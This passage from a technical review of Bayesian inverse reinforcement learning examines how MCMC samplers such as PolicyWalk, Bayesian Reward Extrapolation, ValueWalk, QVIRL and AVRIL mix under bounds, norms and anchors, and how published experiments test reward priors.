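The two-option posteriors above required numerical integration over only one gap. With hundreds of rewards, analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a sampler moves through the space of rewards in small random steps. The share of time it spends in each region approximates that region's posterior probability. The number of steps needed for a good approximation depends on how quickly the sampler mixes, and Ramachandran and Amir argue that bounding the rewards guarantees fast mixing.

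### A random walk that carries its policy along

Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, places a grid with spacing δ over the space of reward vectors and works as follows:

1. Start at a random grid point R and solve the planning problem for its optimal policy π.
2. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid at random and call it R̃.
3. Calculate the action values of π under R̃. If some action now beats the one that π takes, update the policy.
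4. Move to R̃ with probability min{1, p(R̃ | D)/p(R | D)}. Otherwise stay at R.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 3 saves computation. For a fixed policy, action values are linear in the rewards, so the sampler can calculate them without solving a new planning problem. When the optimal policy changes between neighbours, the change is usually small, and a few rounds of improvement starting from π are enough to find the new policy.

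### Where the theorem uses the bound

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a box prior on N states and Rmax = O(1/N), PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps. They rely on a lemma by Applegate and Kannan about walks on a cube with sides from −d to d. Let f be the logarithm of the density. The lemma needs two numbers: L, which limits how steeply f can change, and h, which limits how far f can dip below a straight line drawn between two of its points. A dip separates two peaks, and a random walk crosses deep dips slowly. The number of steps is then

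O(N² d² L² e²ʰ log 1/ε)

The bound on rewards limits h. Every action value lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), so for n observed steps f cannot vary by more than

h = 2βnRmax/(1 − γ)

The printed proof has N in place of n, so it assumes that the number of observed steps equals the number of states. With Rmax = 1/N, h is constant, d² falls as 1/N² and L² grows as N², which gives the stated result. The proof also omits the denominator of the expert model, but restoring it changes only the constants, because the logarithm of a choice probability still varies by an amount proportional to βRmax/(1 − γ).

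The theorem therefore guarantees fast mixing by limiting how much the demonstrations together can change the posterior density. If the analyst observes more steps, Rmax must shrink to keep h constant.

The constants are also large. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1/N, h is 20 and the upper bound on the number of sampler steps includes a factor of e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷. The sampler may be far faster in practice. But reducing h to 1 with 1,000 states and 1,000 observed steps would require an Rmax of 0.00005. No reward vector in the box could then have more than about 2.7 times the posterior density of any other, so the posterior would hardly differ from the prior.

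### Rescaling the mean does not restore the evidence

Ramachandran and Amir remark that the condition on Rmax is "not really a restriction", because the analyst can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing its optimal policy. This is true of any given mean, but restricting rewards to the small box produces a different mean.

Behaviour depends only on the product βRmax, so shrinking the box from Rmax = 1 to Rmax = 1/N is equivalent to assuming that the expert is N times less rational. With N = 1,000, Rmax = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the odds of one action over another are at most e⁰·⁰¹⁸, or 1.018. Under this model, an expert with two actions chooses the better one at most 50.45% of the time, even if one leads permanently to the best state and the other permanently to the worst.

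This can change which option has the highest mean reward. Suppose an expert with β = 1 makes one-step choices, picking B over A in 7 of 10 and A over C in 24 of 30. With a wide box (Rmax = 10), B's posterior mean reward is about 0.9 higher than A's, as the direct comparison suggests.

With Rmax = 0.001, the likelihood is almost flat across the box, and each posterior mean is proportional to the slope of the log-likelihood at zero. That slope is the number of times the expert chose the option minus half the number of times it was on offer:

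| Option | Times offered | Times chosen | Mean reward, up to a common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 27 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 6 | −9 |

A now has the highest mean because it won many comparisons with a weak alternative. Multiplying the three means by any positive constant leaves A in first place.

The analyst could recover the original posterior by raising β as Rmax falls, but h depends on the product of the two, so raising β raises h. In the example with 1,000 states, raising β from 1 to 1,000 raises h from 20 to 20,000 and the theorem's factor from e⁴⁰ to e⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem then gives no useful guarantee that the sampler mixes fast, though this does not prove that it mixes slowly.

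### Random steps on a sphere

A unit norm raises a different problem, because an ordinary random step leaves the sphere. The sampler in Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, by Brown and colleagues, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each weight and divides the result by its L2 norm. It then accepts or rejects the new vector based on the ratio of posterior densities, as PolicyWalk does. The published Atari runs start from a random point on the sphere and take 200,000 steps with σ = 0.005, except in Seaquest, where σ = 0.05. Discarding the first 5,000 steps and keeping every twentieth sample after that leaves 9,750 samples.

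The likelihood compares trajectories using feature totals that the method has already computed, so no step requires planning. The method generates 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours of training to generate one.

A sampler with fast steps can still mix slowly. With 64 weights and σ = 0.005, each proposal turns the weight vector by about 2.3°. Even if the sampler accepted every proposal, the average cosine between the current vector and the starting one would take about 1,270 steps to fall to 0.37. The 9,750 samples would then estimate the mean of a weight about as well as 77 independent draws. An estimate of the fifth percentile, which Brown and colleagues use to detect risky policies, would depend on roughly four effective draws. The calculation applies to directions that the likelihood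 leaves free. At least 53 of the 64 are free, because twelve demonstrations provide at most 11 independent differences between feature totals.

The earlier version by Brown and Niekum also uses σ = 0.005, but divides by the L1 norm. A typical vector on the L1 sphere has an L2 length much smaller than 1, so the same noise turns it by about 14°. Ignoring rejections, the sampler needs 30 to 40 steps to lose most of its correlation with the starting direction. This fits Brown and Niekum's plots for three randomly chosen weights, which they say "appear to be rapidly mixing". The sampler mixes faster because its steps are larger relative to the vector, so a larger σ would achieve the same on the L2 sphere.

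### An acceptance rule that fits one norm only

Accepting by the ratio of posterior densities is correct only if the sampler is as likely to propose w̃ from w as w from w̃. To propose the direction of w̃, the noise may land anywhere along the ray rw̃, where r is positive. The probability of each landing point depends on its squared distance from w,

‖rw̃ − w‖² = r²‖w̃‖² − 2r w̃·w + ‖w‖²

On the L2 sphere both vectors have length 1. Swapping them changes nothing, so the proposal is symmetric and the simple rule is correct.

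Vectors on the L1 sphere have different L2 lengths. A vector with all its weight on one feature has length 1, and one with equal weights on all k features has length 1/√k. The same noise turns a shorter vector further, so the sampler leaves equal-weight directions more quickly than it should. For small steps, the uncorrected sampler behaves as if the prior density of each direction were proportional to ‖w‖². A uniform prior on the L1 surface requires a density proportional to ‖w‖ᵏ, which matches the sampler's implied prior for two features but not for more.

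Brown and Niekum report using a uniform prior and a unit L1 norm. Their printed algorithm accepts proposals by the plain posterior ratio and omits the normalising step, which the text describes separately. If their software combines this acceptance rule with the normalising step as described, the sampler does not target the posterior they specify. With 65 features, the intended prior gives a direction that weights only one feature about 10⁵⁹ times the density of one that weights all features equally, but under the sampler's implicit prior the ratio is only about 65.

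The discrepancy is much smaller for typical draws. Before any data, the largest of the 65 weights has about 7% of the total absolute weight under the intended prior and about 5% under the implicit prior. The implicit prior is close to a uniform prior on the L2 sphere.

The general correction multiplies the acceptance ratio by the probability density of proposing w from w̃ divided by the density of proposing w̃ from w. It is simpler to take the steps on the L2 sphere, include the L1 prior's density for each direction in the posterior, and divide by the L1 norm only when calculating the likelihood.

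### Sampling first and normalising afterwards

An analyst can also sample without the constraint and convert each sample to the chosen convention afterward. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, argue that samplers mix better this way than under identifying restrictions. Their example is latent-variable models, which explain choices through unobserved quantities.

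The multinomial probit model used for the margarine purchases above is an example. A standard sampler alternates between drawing the shoppers' hidden utilities given the coefficients and drawing the coefficients given the utilities. If the analyst fixes the scale of the utilities, each draw can stay close to the last. Parameter expansion adds the undetermined scale back to the model as an extra unknown, lets it vary during sampling, and then divides it out of each sample. PolicyWalk does not draw hidden utilities, so parameter expansion would not automatically make it mix faster.

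Anchors can also slow a reward sampler by making the rewards correlated. Suppose the independent errors in the earlier ten-reward example are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for nine of the rewards and 1 for the tenth. A sampler that redraws each reward in turn, given the others, produces an independent sample on every pass.

Anchoring the tenth reward at zero makes the other nine strongly correlated. Each has a standard deviation of 1.02, but only 0.21 when the other eight are held fixed, so a sampler that updates rewards one at a time moves the group slowly. It takes about 100 passes for the influence of the starting level to fall to 37%. Subtracting the tenth reward from unanchored samples gives exactly the same distribution without the delay. A sampler that moves all nine rewards together could also avoid the delay.

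Normalising afterwards gives the intended posterior only if the prior on the unconstrained rewards induces the intended prior on classes. Suppose one model fixes R(B) = 0 and puts a standard normal prior on R(A). To get the same posterior for the gap R(A) − R(B), an analyst who samples both rewards freely would need to give each a prior variance of 1/2, not 1.

The unconstrained prior should normally be proper too, although Gelfand and Sahu's result allows exceptions. If a sampler proposes symmetric random changes to R(A) and R(B) under a flat prior, the chance of accepting a proposal depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so the sampled gaps form a valid chain of their own. When A is chosen eight times in ten, the gaps settle around the mean of 1.59 found above, while the common level of the two rewards drifts without limit. An analyst should therefore check convergence on invariant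 quantities such as the gap, because raw rewards can look badly mixed when only their level is moving slowly.

### Constraints that create peaks

The warning above that poor normalisations can create several peaks comes from *Normalization in Econometrics* (Hamilton, Waggoner and Zha, 2007), which adds that they can also split confidence intervals into separate pieces. The working-paper version proposes an "identification principle" that the boundaries of the allowed parameter space should lie where the model is locally unidentified, meaning that some nearby parameter values predict the same data.

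For reward weights, the principle favours a unit L2 norm with unknown β over fixing one coefficient. Let v = βw, and suppose the posterior for v has a single round peak at (0, 2), with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each direction. The expert then clearly cares about feature 2 and may or may not care about feature 1.

Fixing the size of the first weight at 1 splits this peak into two halves, one for each sign of v₁. In each half, the second weight becomes the ratio v₂/|v₁|, which has a median of about 10 but exceeds 100 in about 5% of samples. A sampler that changes this ratio in small steps explores these large values slowly, and it can reach the other half only if the ratio passes through infinity. The constraint also excludes directions whose first weight is zero, as Gao warns, and these form a boundary through the middle of the peak, where the data determine v well. With an L2 norm and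 β ≥ 0, the only boundary is at β = 0, where the expert chooses at random and every direction predicts the same behaviour, as the principle requires.

Fixing the reward's units cannot remove posterior peaks that represent different explanations of the behaviour, such as high rewards at different goal states. Models with several experts have additional peaks because swapping the experts' labels does not change the likelihood. Stan's *Problematic Posteriors* states that all known samplers are ineffective when the number of peaks grows super-exponentially, as in mixture models, even if the posterior is proper.

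### Sampling action values instead of rewards

ValueWalk, the sampler by Bajgar and colleagues tested on the 3×3 grid above, uses a proper prior and no constraint. Instead of proposing rewards and planning to find the action values, it proposes action values Q and works back to the rewards:

R = (I − γP̄)Q

Here P̄ gives the probability of each next state and action when the agent follows the best actions under Q. The sampler uses Q to calculate the likelihood and R to calculate the prior. Because it changes coordinates, the prior density needs a Jacobian:

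p(Q) = p_R((I − γP̄)Q) det(I − γP̄)

This calculation takes little compute, and it has a gradient if the choice of best action is replaced with a smooth approximation. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current sample as a particle on a surface that is lowest where the posterior density is highest. The sampler gives the particle a random push and follows its path, which usually ends at a distant point that is still probable.

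A Gaussian prior suits this method because its gradient pulls the path back towards plausible rewards. A box prior has zero gradient inside the box, so a path can run straight out of it, and the sampler must then reject the path. An analyst who wants a box can avoid this by writing each reward as a smooth function of an unbounded variable and including the Jacobian of that transformation in the density.

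Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. The determinant depends only on the optimal policy, so omitting it has little effect once it is clear from the demonstrations which actions are best. With few demonstrations, the effect can be large. In the two-state example above, where the determinant is ten times larger if moving is best, omitting it changes the prior odds from about two to one for moving to about five to one for staying.

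To compare speeds, Bajgar and colleagues ran ValueWalk, PolicyWalk and a version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on grids of three sizes. The table shows the seconds each needed per effective sample, meaning the equivalent of one independent draw:

| Grid | ValueWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PolicyWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 (9 states) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 6×6 (36 states) | 0.71 | 4.18 | 9.00 |
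| 12×12 (144 states) | 0.77 | 18.44 | 246.43 |

On the largest grid, better proposals made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and working with action values gave a further speedup of about 24 times. On the smallest grid, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced distributions that did not differ significantly, and the two Hamiltonian samplers passed a standard convergence check for every reward. Sampling is still slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, while a method that fits an approximate posterior took one to five minutes.

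These results show that a sampler can mix well without a bound, an anchor or a unit norm, but the experiment did not vary the constraint, so they are not evidence that adding one would have slowed mixing. The 3×3 grid also has a terminal state, so behaviour there gives some information about the level of the rewards. In a task that never ends, only the prior would limit that level, and the sampler would have a much wider range of values to cover.

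## What simulation experiments and published practice show

Authors often report their constraint, their prior and their value of β in a line or two. The table below collects these choices for seven methods, five of which have appeared above by name or by task. AVRIL, from Chan and van der Schaar's *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), replaces sampling with neural networks that learn an approximate posterior. Bajgar and colleagues base QVIRL, the most recent method, on the one-to-one link between rewards and optimal action values.

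| Method | Constraint or prior | Treatment of β | Justified or varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk, 2007 (Ramachandran and Amir) | Box prior; also Gaussian and Ising priors | Set by the analyst; no value given for the experiments | Three priors compared on one kind of task |
| Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, 2019 (Brown and Niekum) | Unit L1 norm, uniform prior | No value given | Not varied |
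| Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, 2020 (Brown and colleagues) | Unit L2 norm, non-negative total for the worst demonstration | 1 for Atari, 50 for grids | Norm justified as a common scale for comparing policies; not varied |
| AVRIL, 2021 (Chan and van der Schaar) | Gaussian process with mean 0 and variance 1 | No value given | Chosen "for simplicity" |
| Terrain navigation, 2021 (Ellis and colleagues) | Grid of weights, with a near-uniform prior or a Dirichlet prior on the simplex | Fixed at 0.3 | Both priors compared |
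| ValueWalk, 2024 (Bajgar and colleagues) | No constraint; any proper prior | Set by the analyst | Not varied in the speed tests |
| QVIRL, 2026 (Bajgar and colleagues) | No constraint; Gaussian prior | Set to the simulated expert's true value | β varied in one experiment; prior not varied |

None of these papers applies a bound, a unit norm and an anchor to the same demonstrations. Two of them do compare priors.

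In the terrain study, the near-uniform prior gives zero probability to weight vectors that treat all terrains alike. Ellis and colleagues exclude these vectors because any demonstrations would look optimal under them, which, as explained above, is a problem only if the model treats the expert as perfectly optimal. Three terrains with four possible weights each give 64 vectors. For paths of equal length, the four excluded vectors make up exactly one equivalence class. The remaining 60 vectors are equally probable, so the prior gives 3/60 to a class whose largest and smallest weights differ by 1, and 1/60 to a class where they differ by 3.

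The QVIRL experiments show that an analyst may need to know the rough size of the rewards to choose a prior's scale. QVIRL starts its Gaussian priors with a standard deviation of 50 in a spacecraft-landing task and 1 in a motorway-driving task, to "roughly track the magnitude of rewards". Someone studying a real driver would not know that magnitude. Multiplying each standard deviation by the task's β gives 150 for landing and 5 for driving, so the initial priors encode very different assumptions about how decisive the expert is. Training then adjusts both standard deviations.

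### Gaussian rewards and a uniform prior

In Ramachandran and Amir's main experiment, the analyst's assumptions differed from the simulation. They generated random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states and drew the rewards independently from a Gaussian, but inferred them with a uniform prior. The inference also assumed Boltzmann-rational experts, but neither of the two simulated experts was Boltzmann-rational. One learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the optimal policy. The other maximised its total reward over a fixed number of future steps, slightly fewer than the task called for.

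Under these conditions, the posterior mean beat an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell on both of the paper's scores. This is some evidence that the method tolerates wrong assumptions, but not evidence for the box, because the two methods differ in more than their constraint. Ramachandran and Amir relate the earlier algorithm to a MAP estimate with a Laplacian prior.

The paper gives no value of Rmax for these experiments, and the value matters more as the number of states grows. The largest and smallest of ten independent normal rewards differ by 3.1 standard deviations on average, and with 1,000 rewards the difference is 6.5. For the true class to fit in the box in a typical task, Rmax must be more than half this difference, which is about 1.5 standard deviations with ten states and 3.2 with 1,000. However, the theorem on fast sampling requires Rmax to shrink as states are added.

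One of the two scores is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true rewards, which depends on the rewards' units and zero point. Suppose the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a task has 1,000 states. An estimate with every reward at half its true size has an error of about 16. An estimate with every reward 1 too high has an error of about 32, the same as an estimate of zero everywhere. In a task that never ends, planning with either of the first two estimates gives the optimal policy.

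The distance also grows with the square root of the number of states, so even the all-zero estimate has an error ten times as large with 1,000 states as with ten. The other score, policy loss, is the sum of the shortfalls from every starting state. It depends on the units of the true reward but not on those of the estimate.

For small tasks, Ramachandran and Amir also generated many reward functions and kept those under which the expert produced the same trajectory. For a 16-state task, they plotted the rewards of two states from this set beside samples from their posterior and judged the two sets of points very close. The check is sensible, but a plot of two states' rewards can't show whether the prior distorted the rewards of the other 14.

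### An early comparison of priors

The adventure-game experiment is closer to a test of the constraint itself. Ramachandran and Amir filled dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base and inferred the rewards with uniform, Gaussian and Ising priors. Each state lists the agent's position and facts such as whether it holds a key. States that differ in one such fact are neighbours, and the Ising prior links their rewards:

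p(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s') − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. J controls how strongly their rewards are related, and H controls the overall level.

This density also needs a bound, because for any non-zero J the exponent grows without limit in some direction. If J is negative, so that neighbours tend to have similar rewards, the exponent grows when all rewards rise together. The prior is therefore proper only because the paper limits all rewards to between −Rmax and Rmax. Within that range, a strongly negative J puts the highest density where all rewards are at the same limit, which favours classes with small reward differences.

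The Ising prior's advantage over the other two rests on Euclidean distance alone. A well-chosen H could improve that score by matching the true reward level, even where the level has no effect on behaviour. The paper also doesn't give Rmax or the Gaussian's standard deviation, so a reader can't separate the effect of a prior's shape from that of its scale.

### Nearly optimal experts on small grids

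Brown and colleagues used a score better suited to comparing constraints, the return a policy loses under the true reward. They generated 100 random 6×6 gridworlds, each with four binary features, no terminal states and a discount factor of 0.9, and drew the true weights uniformly from the L1 ball. After inference with β = 50, they planned for the posterior mean reward and measured the resulting policy's loss. No policy can lose more than 10 from any starting state on these grids, because rewards in a grid differ by at most 1.

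| Data | Method | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Random behaviour, ranked | Bayesian Reward Extrapolation | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Random behaviour, treated as expert | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
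| Optimal demonstrations, ranked above random behaviour | Bayesian Reward Extrapolation | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

In 2020 these figures were used to argue that rankings could replace optimal demonstrations if there were ten or more. They are weaker evidence about normalisation. At β = 50, an action worth 0.1 less than the best one has odds of about 150 to 1 against it, so under the model almost every observed move is the best available. This explains the third row, where the behaviour was random, which corresponds to β = 0, and adding more of it did not help.

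Any harm from fixing the length of the weight vector would be hard to detect in this design. A weight vector drawn uniformly from a four-dimensional ball is longer than half the radius in 15 cases out of 16, so a unit L1 norm would rarely be wrong by more than a factor of two. With optimal demonstrations, such an error mostly changes how quickly the posterior narrows. The paper specifies the norm for the true weights, but not the one it used for inference on the grids.

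### Two norms on the same Atari games

The two versions of Bayesian Reward Extrapolation allow a rough comparison of norms. The 2020 paper includes one set of scores for features trained only on rankings, as in the 2019 paper. Both papers used the same 12 demonstrations for each game and trained one policy on the posterior mean reward and another on the MAP reward. The 2020 paper labels the same scores "mean" in one place and "MAP" in another, so the table gives each pair of scores without labels.

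| Game | Unit L1 norm (2019) | Unit L2 norm (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 879 and 1,843 | 3,817 and 4,276 |
| Breakout | 393 and 420 | 390 and 410 |
| Enduro | 450 and 570 | 473 and 479 |
| Seaquest | 967 and 571 | 675 and 671 |
| Space Invaders | 1,438 and 1,440 | 1,482 and 1,396 |

Only Beam Rider shows a large difference in favour of one norm. The later version also changed the features, as noted above, added the prior on the worst demonstration's total, and doubled the length of the chain, so the norm may not have caused the difference. Each score averages 30 games from one trained policy, which measures variation between games but not between training runs.

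### A prior that counts every step

AVRIL trains two networks together. The first outputs a mean and standard deviation for each reward, and the second outputs a single set of action values, which determines the likelihood. A term with strength λ keeps the two consistent by penalizing cases where the reward implied by the action values, Q(s,a) − γQ(s',a'), is improbable under the first network.

Chan and van der Schaar show that if the two networks agree, the standard normal prior adds a penalty of

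½(Q(s,a) − γQ(s',a'))²

for each observed step. They point out that this need not bias the policy, because the method can shift all the action values in a state together to bring the implied rewards closer to zero. In the terms used here, the prior chooses a representative with small rewards.

But the penalty can also change which class the estimate falls in. Suppose the expert chooses A eight times in ten, with β = 1 and a separate reward for each action. The total penalty is ½(8R(A)² + 2R(B)²). Among rewards with a gap R(A) − R(B) = d, the penalty is smallest at R(A) = 0.2d and R(B) = −0.8d, where it is still 0.8d². Adding this to the negative log-likelihood moves the best estimate of the gap from 1.39 to 0.75, and the predicted probability of A from 80% to 68%.

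More data would not remove the bias. The printed objective adds the penalty once per observed step, whereas a Bayesian posterior counts its prior once. The penalty therefore grows as fast as the evidence, and the estimate is still 0.75 after 800 choices of A in 1,000. The bias affects experts whose choices vary, because if the expert always chose A, the penalty could fall to zero without restricting the gap.

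The experiments in the AVRIL paper could not easily have revealed this. The main one uses intensive-care records, where nobody knows the true rewards, and measures how often the learned policy matches the doctors' decisions on ventilation and antibiotics. AVRIL did well on this measure. For rewards, the paper shows heat maps of a single gridworld, and the reward's standard deviation is high in states the expert rarely visited. Any method that leaves the reward at its prior in unvisited states would produce similar maps.

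### The QVIRL gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues tested posteriors much more thoroughly in 2026. QVIRL fits a joint normal distribution to the optimal action values and then derives the rewards from them. The largest of several normal variables is not normally distributed, so the method approximates the next state's value with a normal distribution that has nearly the right mean and variance.

The main test used 100 random 8×8 grids. Each grid had five actions, and with probability 0.1 a random action replaced the intended one. The expert had β = 2 and gave five demonstrations of at most five steps, so it visited at most 25 of the 64 states. ValueWalk supplied 5,000 posterior samples for each grid as a reference. The AVRIL results come from a modified version that is given the transition rule.

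The last column below, calculated from the distribution that generated the rewards, gives the score an analyst would get by ignoring the demonstrations and reporting the prior.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL | Prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from ValueWalk's reward distributions | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 | – |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 | −2.52 |
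| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% | 90% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% | – |

QVIRL reproduces ValueWalk's posterior well, but AVRIL does not. AVRIL ties its reward distribution to one set of action values, which leaves out uncertainty about those values. It still matched poorly after Bajgar and colleagues chose the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten separate grids. In a smaller 3×3 grid, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 made the standard deviation almost zero in eight of nine states, while lowering it to 0.1 returned the prior.

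### Why matched priors test the computation

The appendix shows that the simulation drew every reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and that the inference used the same distribution as its prior. The analyst also knew the true β.

If a simulation draws a reward R from the prior p(R) and then demonstrations D from p(D | R), the true reward given D follows the posterior p(R | D). A correctly calculated 90% interval therefore contains the true reward 90% of the time on average, whatever the prior, as in the box example above. So AVRIL's 52% coverage shows that its approximation is faulty, and QVIRL's 90% shows that its approximation is sound by this measure. Neither figure shows whether a Gaussian prior would suit a real expert.

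The prior alone also reaches 90% coverage, so coverage is a weak test of learning. The log density shows that there was little to learn. If it is an average over states, as its size suggests, ValueWalk improves on the prior by 0.09, about the same as narrowing each reward's standard deviation from 3 to 2.75. AVRIL scores worse than the prior on both measures in the last column.

A mismatched prior could pass a coverage check almost as easily. If the analyst replaced the Gaussian with a uniform prior of the same mean and standard deviation, it would run from −6.2 to 4.2. About 8% of the true rewards lie outside that range, and one such reward is enough to exclude the whole reward function, so the prior would rule out the true function in 99.6% of the grids. Yet before any demonstrations, its 90% intervals would contain 88% of the individual rewards.

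The prior in the QVIRL test does not quite match the simulation, which made a random tenth of the states terminal, and then the tenth with the highest rewards. A terminal state is therefore more likely than not to have a very high reward, but the prior treats it like any other state. Without demonstrations, the prior's 90% intervals would contain about 71% of the rewards of terminal states and 94% of the rest, which still averages 90%. Reporting coverage separately for the two kinds of state would reveal the mismatch. The mismatch may also contribute to ValueWalk's coverage of 88.8%, three standard errors below 90%, though sampling error could also contribute.

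### Policies, and an accidental test of scale

Bajgar and colleagues also scored policies on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the best policy for the true reward gets 100. Policies planned for the posterior mean scored 75 with ValueWalk, 71 with QVIRL and −22 with AVRIL. When scores were averaged over ValueWalk's posterior, the best policy for the true reward scored 64, and the policy planned for the posterior mean scored 112. The best policy for the true reward averaged −4 in the worst tenth of posterior samples.

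According to the paper, the optimal policy does not avoid states whose rewards remain uncertain given the data. In states the expert never visited, most of that uncertainty comes from the prior. The detours a cautious policy takes around such states therefore depend on the prior mean and standard deviation the analyst chooses. In these simulations, those values were correct by design.

One experiment in the appendix, the test of wrong β values described above, does break the match. Its results apply equally to a wrong prior scale, because halving the assumed β while keeping a prior with mean −1 and standard deviation 3 gives the same predictions as keeping the true β and halving the prior's mean and standard deviation.

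On this reading, the experiment suggests that a slightly too narrow reward prior does less harm than one that is too wide. With little data, setting β deliberately low even gave better predictions of the expert's best action than using the true β. The result may not hold for a box prior, because a narrow box rules out large rewards entirely, while a narrow Gaussian only makes them less likely.

### Varying only the constraint

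An experiment to isolate the effect of a constraint would hold the true rewards, the demonstrations and β fixed, change only the analyst's constraint, and score a quantity that does not depend on the representative. Simple cases can be calculated without simulation. Suppose the true rewards of A and B are independent standard normals and β = 1. The table gives the share of experts whose true reward gap between A and B lies inside the analyst's 90% interval, both before the analyst observes any choices and in the limit of unlimited choices.

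| Analyst's constraint and prior | No data | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Independent standard normal rewards (matched) | 90% | 90% |
| R(B) = 0, R(A) standard normal | 76% | 90% |
| Both rewards uniform on [−1, 1] | 67% | 76% |
| R(B) = 0, R(A) uniform on [−1, 1] | 48% | 47% |
| Rewards sum to 0 and have unit L2 norm | 68% | 0% |

The anchor in the second row makes the prior on the gap too narrow but excludes no gap, so the data eventually outweigh it. The box excludes the 16% of experts whose gap is larger than 2, and the anchor with a bound excludes the 48% whose gap is larger than 1. As data accumulate, coverage approaches 90% for the remaining experts and zero for the excluded ones. Under the unit norm, the interval starts as −1.41 to 1.41, which contains most gaps, but the data shrink it to one of its endpoints.
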